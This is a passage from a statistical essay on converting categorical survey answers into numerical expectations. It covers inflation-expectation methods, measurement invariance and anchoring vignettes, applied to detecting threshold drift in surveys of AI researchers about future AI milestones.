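mₜ = wₜHₜ + (1 − wₜ)Lₜ, where wₜ = −aₜ/(bₜ − aₜ)

The answers determine the weight w, but there are now two unknown thresholds in every wave. Seitz's solution was to assume that they change gradually. In its simplest version each threshold follows a random walk, which means that it equals its previous value plus a random shock:

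Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + shock

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + shock

Statisticians call this a state-space model. It has one equation for the hidden quantities, here the thresholds, and another that links them to something observable. Ideally the observable quantity would be the mean expectation, but that is what the analyst is trying to find out. Users of the method have therefore put the actual change in inflation in its place:

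actual changeₜ = wₜHₜ + (1 − wₜ)Lₜ + errorₜ

A procedure called the Kalman filter then works through the survey waves in order. At each wave, it predicts the change in inflation from the latest answers and the previous thresholds, compares the prediction with the actual change, and moves the thresholds part of the way towards the values that would have made the prediction correct. The size of this adjustment depends on how much the analyst thinks thresholds vary compared with the other errors.

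With the earlier answers of 50% "higher" and 10% "lower", the weight on the upper threshold is exactly 1, so the model predicts that inflation will rise by H. Suppose H is 1 point and inflation rises by 1.5. If the filter corrects 40% of each error, it moves H to 1.2. After three more waves with the same answers and the same rise in inflation, H reaches 1.44. The experts' threshold may have risen, or it may have been 1 all along and they expected a rise of 1 point each time and were wrong four times in a row. The filter raises H in both cases. Carlson and Parkin assume that experts are right on average over the whole period, whereas this model adjusts H after every wave to bring the experts' estimated expectations closer to actual inflation.

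Henzel and Wollmershäuser repeat Nardo's objection that there is no economic or psychological reason for a threshold to follow a random walk. Seitz had estimated thresholds by comparing people's answers about whether prices had gone up with the official figures, then applied those thresholds to their answers about the future. Pesaran had proposed a similar method in 1984. Both methods assume that people are equally sensitive to past and future changes, and that they perceive past inflation correctly on average.

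Claveria, Pons and Suriñach (2006), in *Quantification of Expectations. Are They Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared nine conversion methods, including two state-space models of their own. In one model the thresholds followed a random walk, and in the other each threshold equalled a fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. They first simulated the answers of 50 respondents over 200 periods, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The root-mean-square error was 2.03 for the Carlson-Parkin method, 2.29 for Seitz's version of it, and 0.29 and 0.22 for the two new models.

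This is weaker support for moving thresholds than it looks, because Claveria and colleagues gave every respondent in the simulation the same fixed thresholds of plus and minus 5. The flexible models did better because their estimates were compared with the actual changes, and a model that continually adjusts its thresholds to match actual changes will end up close to them. In a second simulation, respondents' expectations were wrong by 0.5 on average. The average error of the Carlson-Parkin series rose from almost nothing to 1.36, while the two state-space series still had average errors of 0.00 and 0.02. Claveria and colleagues count this in the new models' favour. They are right about forecasting, but it is a defect when measuring beliefs, because the estimated "expectations" do not show the respondents' bias.

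The same problem affects Claveria and colleagues' results from real surveys. They estimated the models on manufacturers' answers about their own selling prices in 14 European Union countries from 1991 to 1997, then forecast producer prices one month ahead until the end of 2000. For the euro area, the typical error was 1.74 with the Carlson-Parkin method, 2.12 with Seitz's, and 0.75 and 0.82 with the new models. Seitz's moving thresholds therefore did worse than Carlson-Parkin's fixed ones. The new models also had little advantage over a naive forecast. The random-walk version beat it in 12 of the 14 countries, but the difference was statistically significant only in Finland. Good forecasts from a moving-threshold model are weak evidence that respondents' thresholds have moved.

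### Asking experts for their thresholds

Henzel and Wollmershäuser used a more direct method. In July 2004 they added a question to the World Economic Survey asking each expert for the current inflation rate in her country, the rate above which she would mark "higher", and the rate below which she would mark "lower". This method does not depend on how accurately she forecasts.

The question was harder to answer than it looks. Only 285 of the 437 experts who replied gave a complete and usable set of answers. Some left blanks, 35 gave two thresholds on the same side of the current rate, and 37 wrote the same number three times. The last two groups made up about one reply in six, and their answers made no sense as thresholds, even though they were professional economists describing a form they filled in every quarter.

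The usable answers came from countries with inflation between −1.5% and 22%, after the exclusion of Zimbabwe, where it was far higher. Henzel and Wollmershäuser fitted a straight line to each threshold, measured from the current inflation rate π:

upper threshold = 0.27 + 0.153π

lower threshold = −0.23 − 0.134π

The thresholds widen as inflation rises, so the assumption of a constant threshold does not seem reasonable here. This widening resembles the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, according to which people notice a change in a weight or a sound only if it is large enough in proportion to the original. The Carlson-Parkin assumption of symmetry does seem reasonable, because about 60% of the experts gave thresholds equally far from the current rate and the difference between the two slopes was not statistically significant.

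The lines give a rough estimate of the drift to expect. The average expert needs to foresee a rise of 1.04 points before she answers "higher" when inflation is 5%, but only 0.58 points when it is 2%. In a country where inflation fell from 5% to 2%, as it did in several rich countries during the 1990s, thresholds would have shrunk by almost half. If 50% of experts answered "higher" and 10% "lower" in both years, the mean expected rise would have been 1.04 points when inflation was 5% and 0.58 points when it was 2%.

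This calculation treats differences between countries as if they were changes over time. But an expert in a country with 15% inflation may have wide thresholds because inflation there has always been erratic, or because forecasters there have different habits, and her thresholds might not narrow quickly if inflation fell. Henzel and Wollmershäuser say they see no reason to avoid the calculation. Current inflation also explained only about a third of the variation in individual experts' thresholds. An earlier study by Batchelor, of eight European countries from 1974 to 1982, even found that thresholds narrowed when inflation was higher. He derived his thresholds with the Carlson-Parkin method, which makes them less trustworthy than thresholds that experts report themselves, but he too concluded that a constant threshold was untenable. Asking the same experts the question again a few years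 later would have settled much of this.

Carlson and Parkin had to assume that expectations were unbiased, but Henzel and Wollmershäuser could test this because they had thresholds from an independent source. On average, American experts overestimated inflation by 0.43 percentage points. British experts overestimated it by 0.30 and Italian experts by 0.20, though with less statistical certainty. There was no significant bias in France, Germany, Japan or the euro area. When the threshold was made proportional to inflation but expectations were still assumed to be unbiased, the thresholds for France, Britain and the United States remained negative. The same assumption also made Germany's threshold only 5% of the inflation rate, or 0.1 points when inflation is 2%, about a fifth of what experts reported.

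### Words and numbers from the same households

The University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers allows a different check. It first asks Americans whether prices in general will go up, go down or stay where they are over the next 12 months, and then asks by how many per cent. An analyst can convert the verbal answers into a series of average expectations without using the numerical answers, and then compare the series with them.

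*Quantifying survey expectations* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2015) used these data to test the assumptions of the Carlson-Parkin method. It found strong evidence against thresholds that are constant, symmetrical or the same for everyone, and against unbiasedness. An earlier version, *Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2013), matched worded and numerical answers from 1979 to 2012. A more general model, which let thresholds vary, came closer to the households' own numbers than the Carlson-Parkin method did, and the improvement was most notable in the 2008 recession. A likely reason is that a single threshold fitted to three decades has to cover both years of steady prices and months of violent swings.

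Much of the gain came from dropping the assumption that people are right on average over the whole period. When Lahiri and Zhao instead fixed the scale within a moving time window, the results matched the numerical answers significantly better. In the 2015 version, a time-varying calibration produced a series that tracked those answers well in very different periods. This is better evidence than a successful forecast of inflation, because the benchmark is what the same people said they expected. It is still indirect evidence about thresholds, because a time-varying calibration can correct for any changing gap between verbal and numerical answers, and drift is only one possible reason for such a gap.

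The numbers are also a doubtful benchmark. In *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations*, Zhao (2021) reports that more than 15% of households' numerical answers since 2010 exceeded 5% in absolute value, while inflation averaged 1.7%. He treats verbal and numerical answers as two imperfect measures of the same belief. The numbers also can't directly reveal a household's threshold, because the numerical question depends on the verbal answer. A respondent who says prices will go up is then asked by how much, so her number can never contradict her verbal answer.

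Some answers to the Michigan survey were also ambiguous in a way that no threshold model could have resolved. About 11% of respondents say that prices will stay the same but explain, when the interviewer checks, that they mean prices will keep rising at the same rate. Zhao discards the data from before March 1982 because it was unclear which meaning respondents intended. A household that expected 4% inflation every year could have answered "same" or "up", depending on how it understood the question. In a long series, the "same" answers from such households would look like the result of a very high threshold.

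### Thresholds that depend on who is answering

The general model that Lahiri and Zhao used is a hierarchical ordered probit. It is called hierarchical because the thresholds have equations of their own. In the version that Zhao sets out, a person's expectation is the sum of a national average for the month, the effects of her characteristics and circumstances, and a random error. Her thresholds depend on her age, sex, education, income and region, which W stands for:

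lower threshold = −exp(Wβ₁)

upper threshold = lower threshold + exp(Wβ₂)

The β terms measure how strongly each characteristic matters. An exponential is always positive, so the lower threshold stays below zero and the upper one stays above the lower. A fourth equation lets the spread of the random error vary with the same characteristics and with the news people have heard.

Zhao estimated the model from 294,055 answers given between March 1982 and December 2020. Thresholds varied significantly with age, sex, education and income. For example, the lower threshold differed by a factor of about 1.5 between people over 65 and people under 30. It is less clear which group has the larger one, because Zhao writes that the lower threshold is closer to zero for older, male and well-educated respondents, but his equations and printed coefficients imply the opposite.

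If the share of respondents over 65 grows, the average threshold shifts too. A model of this kind can correct for the shift if the organisers have recorded the relevant respondent characteristics.

It is unclear how well the model separates thresholds from beliefs. If women's expectations and thresholds are all half a point higher than men's, both sexes will give the same answers. Zhao lets age, sex, education and income affect both expectations and thresholds, so the two effects can be told apart mainly because the equations are linear for expectations and exponential for thresholds. He also assumes that news affects expectations but not thresholds, though a household that has just heard alarming news about prices might well start to answer "up" for smaller expected increases.

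### Measuring disagreement

A moving threshold also distorts estimates of how much people disagree. A common measure codes the answers as −1, 0 and 1 and takes their standard deviation, which works out as

√(U + D − (U − D)²)

In the example where expectations stay the same and the threshold rises from 1 to 1.5, this measure falls from 0.66 to 0.57. Disagreement seems to decline, although beliefs are spread as widely as before.

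Mokinski, Sheng and Yang compared several alternatives in 2015. According to Zhao, their most accurate measure for short-run inflation expectations modifies the formula for s above, 2d/(b − a), in two ways. It replaces the normal curve with one that has fatter tails, and it lets the threshold follow a random walk instead of staying fixed. A state-space model estimates the moving threshold by comparing the answers with average inflation over the past 12 months.

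Zhao tested this measure and others against the spread of the households' numerical answers. The measure with the moving threshold explained 55% of the variation in that spread, while five measures that use only the shares of answers each explained between about 22% and 37%. Zhao's own model splits the total spread into disagreement between people and each person's uncertainty, and the two parts together explained 54%. At the start of the COVID pandemic, uncertainty rose sharply while disagreement fell. But he estimates uncertainty from the random error in people's answers, and thresholds that waver from one moment to the next would also increase that error.

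The improvement from 37% to 55% is substantial, but the moving threshold may not account for all of it. The measure with the moving threshold contains information about recent inflation that the other five lack, and people tend to disagree more when inflation is high. Zhao's results also depend heavily on which outside series sets the scale. His estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.84 with the measure by Mokinski, Sheng and Yang when he used recent inflation, but only 0.30 when he used the average of the households' numerical answers.

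### Events without a track record

HLMI will arrive at most once, perhaps decades from now, so there is no series of past outcomes, like monthly inflation figures, from which to estimate the threshold at which an AI researcher calls it "likely". This rules out both the original Carlson-Parkin calibration, which averages over past outcomes, and the state-space models, in which the Kalman filter compares its predictions with outcomes.

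An analyst could still borrow the assumption of symmetry. Even odds would replace "no change", and the thresholds for "unlikely" and "likely" would lie equally far below and above even odds on the log-odds scale. But this would hide uniform drift, because a fall in both thresholds would look like a rise in average belief. The assumption is also doubtful, because the boundaries of 35% and 61% that follow from people's typical translations of the words are not equally far from even odds.

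Short-term questions could substitute for the missing outcomes. Organisers could ask about AI results due within a year, estimate the thresholds from what happens, and apply them to the answers about HLMI. This assumes that experts use "likely" in the same way for next year and for 2050 and, again, that they forecast correctly. If researchers give 70% to events that happen 90% of the time, the analyst will conclude that they say "likely" only when they are very confident, and will then overestimate their confidence about HLMI. AI researchers could be wrong in one direction for years, as American inflation experts were in the early 1990s.

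The direct question of July 2004 is easier to transfer. A survey could ask each expert how probable an event must be before she would call it "likely", and repeat the question in every wave. This requires no outcome data, and a change in her answers would be evidence of drift. Some replies would be incoherent, as one in six was in the Ifo survey, and an expert may not follow the rule she reports. Her stated threshold would still be better than one the analyst assumes. It might also be easier to give than the inflation thresholds were, because she would name only one number for each word.

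Comparing each person's verbal and numerical answers also works without data on outcomes. If experts who put an event at 60% mostly answered "about even" in one wave and "likely" in the next, their threshold for "likely" has probably fallen. The organisers would have to ask for the number separately, not as a follow-up that depends on the verbal answer, or they would repeat the weakness of the Michigan design.

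A hierarchical ordered probit could help when the mix of respondents changes, for example if younger researchers or company employees have different thresholds and make up a growing share of the sample. It would need a large sample, and no survey of AI researchers can approach Zhao's 294,055 answers. It also can't detect a drift that all groups share unless something outside the model fixes the scale, such as the hypothetical cases known as anchoring vignettes.

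Questions about the speed of progress most closely resemble the inflation questions, and the Ifo experts' answers suggest how such questions could mislead. If thresholds widen with the current rate of change, researchers used to rapid progress would need to expect a larger acceleration before they answered "faster". A survey could then record fewer such answers even when researchers expected progress to speed up by more points than before.

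## Testing several questions together for drift

A survey that asks several related questions allows a partial check on thresholds without data on outcomes. If AI researchers become more confident about AI progress in general, their answers to all the related questions should move together. If the answers to one question move much further than the rest, the thresholds for that question may have changed.

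Psychologists developed most of the tools for this check to compare groups, such as girls and boys sitting the same test. Measurement invariance holds when people with the same belief, ability or mood give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review methods for finding the questions that break this condition. An analyst can apply many of these methods to a repeated survey by treating each wave as a group. Invariance across waves is called longitudinal measurement invariance. According to *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, researchers have paid less attention to invariance over time than between groups, and often compare averages without testing for it.

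### A factor model for ordered answers

The longitudinal factor model adds one level to the ordered probit. A respondent's latent belief on question j in wave t is

xⱼₜ = λⱼₜηₜ + uⱼₜ

Here η is a common factor that influences all her answers, such as her general confidence about AI progress. The loading λ measures how strongly a question depends on that factor. The remainder, u, covers everything specific to the question, including chance, and its variance is called the unique variance. Thresholds turn x into an answer as before, and each question can have its own thresholds in each wave.

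In a panel, an expert who is unusually sceptical about robot surgeons in one wave will probably still be in the next. The analyst therefore lets an expert's u for a question correlate across waves. *A Tutorial on Cross Wave Measurement Invariance Testing with Item Factor Analysis* (Padgett, 2023) explains this for a model with three questions and two waves. A repeated cross-section doesn't need this correlation, because different people answer each time.

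The scale is again undetermined, so the analyst has to fix some quantities. Liu (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Longitudinal Measurement Non-Invariance*, adapts a set of constraints that Millsap and Yun-Tein proposed in 2004:

- One question, the marker, has a loading of 1 in every wave, which gives η its unit.
- The mean of η is 0 in one wave, the reference wave. The model estimates it in the others.
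- The unique variances are 1 in the reference wave.
- The latent beliefs have no intercepts, so their averages can change only through η and the loadings.
- One threshold for each question, and a second one for the marker, are the same in all waves.

The constraint on thresholds already assumes that some cut-offs have not drifted, and other schemes assume more. *Implications of alternative parameterizations in structural equation models for longitudinal categorical variables* describes one that sets the first two thresholds to 0 and 1 and keeps the others the same over time. It finds that published advice on these choices conflicts, causing confusion and possibly misuse of the models.

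### The test sequence

The analyst starts with a loose model, adds one set of constraints at a time, and checks whether the fit becomes clearly worse. Liu, Millsap and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Data with Ordered-Categorical Measures*, use four steps:

| Step | What must be the same in every wave | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which questions depend on which factor | Respondents understand the subject differently |
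| Loadings | How strongly each question depends on the factor | Some questions have gained or lost relevance to it |
| Thresholds | The cut-offs between answers | Respondents use the answer categories differently |
| Unique variances | The spread peculiar to each question | Influences other than the factor have become stronger or weaker |

*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* interprets failures at the first three steps as the three kinds of response shift, with failure at the threshold step interpreted as recalibration. It also treats equal thresholds as sufficient for comparing average scores. Liu proves that, with ordered answers, the comparison also requires equal unique variances. This is because the share who answer "likely" depends on the spread of beliefs as well as their average. If the threshold starts 0.52 standard deviations above the average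 belief and the spread grows by half, "likely" answers rise from 30% to 36%, even though the average and the threshold stay the same.

Analysts can judge the loss of fit with a chi-square difference test, which gives the probability of a loss at least that large if the added constraints were true. They also use changes in fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) equals 1 for a perfect fit and falls as fit worsens, while RMSEA and SRMR rise. Padgett's rules allow the CFI to fall by up to 0.01 and the other two to rise by up to 0.01, and he also checks whether the estimates are plausible. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, a study of a risk assessment for men on parole, used a CFI limit of 0.002 at its final step, which would reject a fall of 0.005 that Padgett's limit allows.

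Padgett uses a permutation test for the structure step. He shuffles the wave labels 10,000 times, refits the model each time, and counts how often the shuffled data fit worse than the real data. Earlier work found that this test controls false alarms better than the usual chi-square test. Kite, Jorgensen and Chen (2018) applied the idea to ordered answers in *Random Permutation Testing Applied to Measurement Invariance Testing with Ordered-Categorical Indicators*.

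### Three questions in two waves

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will reach milestones A, B and C by 2035 and offers the answers "unlikely", "about even" and "likely". Beliefs about all three milestones depend equally on general confidence, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Between the waves, the average belief rises by 0.20 on every question. Experts also lower their "likely" threshold for C by 0.40, but their other thresholds stay the same.

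| Question | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Shift at the lower threshold | Shift at the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% → 23% | 30% → 37% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 50% → 42% | 20% → 26% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 20% → 15% | 40% → 64% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average belief moved relative to each threshold. An analyst can calculate these shifts from the percentages with Φ⁻¹.

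If she holds all thresholds equal across waves, she must explain all six shifts with a single rise in confidence. The best single figure is roughly their average, 0.27. It implies that 51% would answer "likely" on C, but 64% did, so the fit is worse. If she frees C's "likely" threshold, the other five shifts each imply a rise of 0.20, and she attributes the remaining 0.40 of the sixth shift to a change in that threshold. If she had ignored the drift, she would have overstated the rise in confidence by a third.

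Which step of the test fails depends on the analyst's procedure. Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, show that constraints chosen only to identify the loose model can become real restrictions once other constraints are added, so different choices lead to different conclusions. They recommend testing the thresholds before the loadings, because equal loadings alone, or equal unique variances alone, do not restrict the loose model and so cannot be tested. Padgett follows this order.

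Liu's constraints hold C's lower threshold equal across surveys, and in the example the test correctly fails at C's upper threshold. In Wu and Estabrook's order, the analyst holds all the thresholds equal but lets the average and spread of each latent belief change. With only two thresholds per question, this model can fit any percentages. It reproduces C's answers exactly with an average of 0.80 and a spread of 1.58, so the threshold step passes automatically and the problem appears later, as an odd loading, average and spread for C. This version of the threshold test can fail only when a question has at least four answer options.

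An odd movement may also have a cause other than thresholds. If both of C's boundaries had shifted by 0.60, experts might have lowered both thresholds by 0.40, or a breakthrough might have raised their confidence in C alone. The constraints don't allow for a change in belief about a single question, so the analyst would have to attribute the shift to a change in how the question works. That is reasonable for a depression questionnaire, where every item is meant to reflect the same condition, but much less so for AI milestones, because coding and robotics can progress at different speeds.

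### Drift that all questions share

No test in the sequence can detect thresholds that all move together because, as with a single question, lower thresholds have the same effect on the answers as stronger beliefs. In the factor model, lowering each question's thresholds by λd is equivalent to raising general confidence by d, as Wallin and Huang show for comparisons between groups. In the example, the second-wave percentages would be the same if no belief had changed, all the thresholds had fallen by 0.20, and C's "likely" threshold had fallen by 0.60. The fit statistics would also be the same, and adding respondents or questions would not help distinguish the two explanations. The analyst reports a change in belief only because her constraints attribute any change the questions share to η.

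This is a serious weakness, because many of the likely causes of drift, such as experts becoming less afraid of sounding alarmist, would affect every question at once. Padgett gives a similar example from schools, where pupils judge themselves against the people around them. If everyone around a pupil becomes more diligent, she may rate herself lower on every question about effort without working any less.

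If the loadings differ, an analyst can partly detect an equal fall in all thresholds but may misread it. Suppose question A has a loading of 1, question B has a loading of 0.5, and experts lower their thresholds by 0.40 on both. An analyst who uses A as the reference concludes that general confidence rose by 0.40. She therefore expects a movement of 0.20 on B, observes 0.40, and concludes that only B's threshold fell, by 0.20.

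Drift that affects most of the questions is nearly as hard to interpret. Factor models assume that response shift affects only a minority of the questions, according to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, a review of the health literature. If two of three questions drift by the same amount, the third looks like the one that changed.

### Partial invariance and the choice of reference questions

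When a question fails, the analyst can free its thresholds and keep the other constraints. With this approach, called partial invariance, she can still compare average beliefs as long as the remaining questions link the waves correctly. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* used it with psychiatric outpatients before and after treatment. Five items failed the loading step, so the researchers left them unconstrained. They found no significant change in the thresholds of the other items, and the CFI stayed at 0.90. This is some evidence that treatment did not change how patients used particular questions, but patients could still have become more or less willing to report symptoms of every kind.

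The results depend on which questions serve as the reference, or anchor. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions. Respondents from two groups who are at the same underlying level answer the first three alike, but the second group's log-odds of a positive answer are 0.6 higher on the fourth question and 0.8 higher on the fifth. If an analyst wrongly takes the fifth as the anchor, the second group's average appears 0.8 higher than it is. The fifth question then appears stable, while the first three appear to have shifted by 0.8 in the other direction and the fourth by 0.2. This description fits the data as well as the correct one.

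Several methods choose anchors from the data. One picks the solution with the smallest total shift, which for questions with equal loadings means treating the median shift as zero. In Wallin and Huang's example the median is zero, so this method gives the right answer. If three of the five questions had shifted by 0.8, it would have treated those three as stable and the other two as shifted. Another common method starts with a provisional set of anchors, removes questions that look unstable, and repeats until the set stops changing. But each set determines which questions look unstable in the next round, so the final set may still be wrong.

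An analyst can also allow every question to shift, assuming in advance that the shifts are small and centred on zero. This avoids choosing an anchor but assumes that there is no general drift. Comparing questions only in pairs requires neither an anchor nor that assumption, but it doesn't show which question in a pair changed, and two questions that drifted equally look stable.

### Old questions in educational tests

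Test publishers face a version of this problem whenever they reuse questions to compare students from different years. Item parameter drift is their term for a change over time in how a question works. For example, a question may become easier because answers have leaked or because schools now teach the topic earlier. If the publisher treats the question as unchanged, it will overestimate students' progress.

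*A Study of the Temporal Stability of IRT Item Parameter Estimates* compared administrations of American tests 14 to 52 months apart. Questions from the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, were more likely to be stable than questions from achievement tests in biology or in American history and social studies. Instability seemed to depend more on differences in ability between the samples than on the time between administrations. In repeated cross-sections of experts, what looks like drift may therefore come from a change in who answered.

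Test publishers also check how much drift affects the results. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021) examined questions from the MAP Growth school test that were calibrated before May 2013. It re-estimated their properties from tests taken between autumn 2017 and spring 2019, identified the questions that were probably unstable, and estimated how the drift affected students' ability scores. An expert survey could do the same, but it would have few stable questions left if several turned out to have drifted.

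The effect of drift depends on how many people and questions it affects. *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* simulated an adaptive test in which only some test takers had been exposed to the drifting questions, and found a very limited short-term effect on question calibration. *Adaptive measurement of change in the context of item parameter drift* (2025) simulated the measurement of individual progress, and found that the number of drifting questions influenced how often the method detected real change and how often it reported change that had not occurred. These results are compatible because the first concerns question calibration and the second concerns the detection of change. A change in a profession's norms would resemble drift that reaches everyone much more than it would resemble a leaked question that few people have seen.

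### An example from a health survey

A single question can determine whether a difference between groups is significant. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) analysed a depression questionnaire that kidney patients filled in several times, and compared patients on dialysis with patients who had not started it. The model first showed a significant difference in depression between the groups, but the difference was much larger on one item, about enjoyment, than on the others. The item-specific effect was 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.27). Once the model allowed for this effect, the difference in depression was no longer significant.

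This bias came from a difference between groups, so it does not measure drift between waves. The researchers also tested for drift between waves, using 18 extra parameters, and found no convincing evidence of it (p = 0.19). The enjoyment item came closest to showing a change (p = 0.07). The case still shows that a modest shift in one question can decide a study's main result when the true difference is small.

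Other health questionnaires have been less stable. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a 2016 study by Fried and colleagues, which found that the structure and item properties of several widely used depression scales changed between assessments. A fall in a patient's total score on such a scale may therefore not mean that her depression has eased by the same amount.

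### Small samples and rare answers

Small samples make drift hard to detect. In the three-question example, the evidence for drift is that C's upper boundary shifted by 0.40 more than A's. With 100 different respondents in each wave, the standard error of that difference is about 0.26 if answers to the two questions are unrelated, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 respondents per wave, the standard error is about 0.08, and the drift would be easy to detect. Elosua (2011), in *Assessing Measurement Equivalence in Ordered-Categorical Data*, noted that no earlier account of the factor model for ordered answers had evaluated its power to find real differences or its rate of false alarms.

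Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 10,000 respondents per wave, a threshold shift of 0.06 would be statistically significant, even though it would raise the share of "likely" answers only from 40% to about 42%. This is one reason researchers look at the CFI and similar measures alongside the chi-square test.

Even in samples of reasonable size, a threshold's position is uncertain when few people are on one side of it. *Adaptation and Validation of the 14-Item Religious and Spiritual Struggles Scale*, a study of Russian Orthodox women, merged neighbouring answers when fewer than five people chose one of them in each of at least two waves. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but it removes the threshold between the merged answers, so nobody can test whether it moved.

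It can also leave a question with only two answers. Liu explains that a test of threshold invariance then needs extra constraints, such as fixing the mean of the common factor at zero in every wave. In a study of changing expert opinion, that would mean assuming that general confidence had not changed.

### How much non-invariance matters

Researchers disagree about what to do after a failed test. A strict comparison of average answers requires every step to hold, including equal unique variances, and Liu expects many surveys to fall short of this standard. If researchers drop the questions that fail, the remaining ones may no longer cover the subject. A survey of AI progress that dropped every question about robotics might pass the test but would provide little information about physical work.

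Liu proposes measuring the practical effect of a failure. The analyst estimates the change in the common factor twice, once with the doubtful thresholds free and once with them held equal, and treats the difference as the bias. In the three-question example the two estimates are 0.20 and 0.27, so the bias is 0.07. That matters when the true rise is 0.20, but would hardly matter if the rise were 2. *Evaluating Measurement Invariance in Categorical Data Latent Variable Models with the EPC-Interest* (2015) takes a similar approach, using a statistic that estimates how much the result of interest would change if the analyst relaxed a particular constraint.

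This seems a better guide than any fixed CFI cut-off because it expresses the problem in the same units as the finding. Common standards for a "large" shift would still help, and *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) works towards them. But Wallin and Huang warn against using one method's cut-offs for another. They also point out that shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in a total score, while small shifts in the same direction add up. The number of failed questions is therefore a poor measure of the bias.

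Liu's comparison still leaves out any drift that all the questions share. If every threshold fell by 0.20 while beliefs stayed the same, both estimates would show a rise of 0.20 and the calculated bias would be zero.

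## Reference questions that reveal thresholds

If every threshold falls by the same amount, comparing the main questions with one another won't show it. Organisers need something they know has stayed the same between waves. They can write a hypothetical case, ask for a number as well as a word, return to an old forecast, or wait for events to happen.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette describes a hypothetical person or situation, which respondents rate using the same answer categories as the main question. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the method to compare countries in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. One of their questions asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents also answered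 it for invented people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Moses is equally powerless whoever reads about him, so if one group gives him "little say" and another "no say at all", the groups are probably using the answers differently.

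This inference needs two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described situation in the same way, apart from random error. Response consistency means that each person applies the same thresholds to the vignettes as to herself. A respondent violates response consistency if she requires more influence to rate herself as having "a lot of say" than to rate Jane that way.

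The simplest correction replaces a person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. With Moses, Jane and Alison, the new scale runs from 1 (below Moses) through 2 (level with Moses), 3 (between Moses and Jane) and so on up to 7 (above Alison). Suppose two women both answer "some say" for themselves. One gives Moses "no say at all", Jane "a lot of say" and Alison "unlimited say", so her score is 3. The other gives Moses "no say at all", Jane "little say" and Alison "a lot of say", so her score is 5, and her "some say" describes more influence than the first woman's.

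King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. The recoding reversed the order. 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

Recoding works less well when people give two vignettes the same rating or rate them in an unexpected order. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* had to allow for both. A tie can leave a range of possible scores instead of one. Recoding also needs plenty of answer categories. If an AI survey offered only "unlikely", "about even" and "likely", an expert who rated three vignettes in the expected order without ties would have to use each answer once. Her own forecast would always match one of those ratings, so the recoded score would add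 nothing to her original answer.

### The joint model

King and colleagues also built an ordered probit that estimates beliefs and thresholds together. In the notation used so far, with i for the respondent and j for the vignette, it has three parts:

own belief: xᵢ = Xᵢβ + ηᵢ + error

perceived level of vignette j: zᵢⱼ = θⱼ + error

thresholds: c₁ᵢ = Vᵢγ₁, and cₖᵢ = cₖ₋₁,ᵢ + exp(Vᵢγₖ)

X stands for the characteristics that affect belief and V for those that affect thresholds, and the two lists may overlap. η covers personal differences in belief not captured by X, and the model can estimate it only if the survey has several questions on the same subject. The thresholds turn x and z into answers as before.

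The equations include both assumptions. The level θⱼ has no subscript for the respondent because of vignette equivalence, and the same thresholds apply to x and z because of response consistency. The threshold equations resemble those in Zhao's model of inflation expectations, but here the vignettes provide evidence about the thresholds.

To study drift, an analyst adds the wave to both X and V. Take the survey in which "likely" answers rose from 30% to 45%, and add a vignette that 40% of experts rate "likely" in the first wave. For simplicity, let perceptions of the vignette vary as much as beliefs do. The second wave could then come out in several ways:

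| Experts who rate the vignette "likely" in the second wave | Change in threshold | Change in average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | up by 0.40 |
| 48% | down by 0.20 | up by 0.20 |
| 56% | down by 0.40 | none |

King and colleagues suggest giving the vignettes to only a random part of the sample or, in a repeated survey, in only some of the waves. Giving them to a random part of the sample is harmless here, but leaving them out of some waves defeats the purpose of measuring drift. If only the first wave includes vignettes, the model can predict later thresholds only from respondents' characteristics, so it will miss any drift that all experts share.

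An ordinary ordered probit estimated Chinese respondents' political influence at 0.67 standard deviations above Mexican respondents'. The joint model estimated it at 0.36 below, because its estimated thresholds were much lower in China. The joint model's result is plausible, but nobody has an independent measure of political influence to check it against.

Eyesight provides a better test. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and tested half of them with an eye chart. On average, the Chinese respondents could see at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can see at 10.8 metres. The equivalent distance for the Slovaks was 8.0 metres, so their sight was better. In the ordinary model, there was almost no difference between the countries (0.01 standard deviations). In the joint model, the Chinese respondents'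 sight was worse by 0.46, which matches the direction of the eye-test result.

### Whether the assumptions hold

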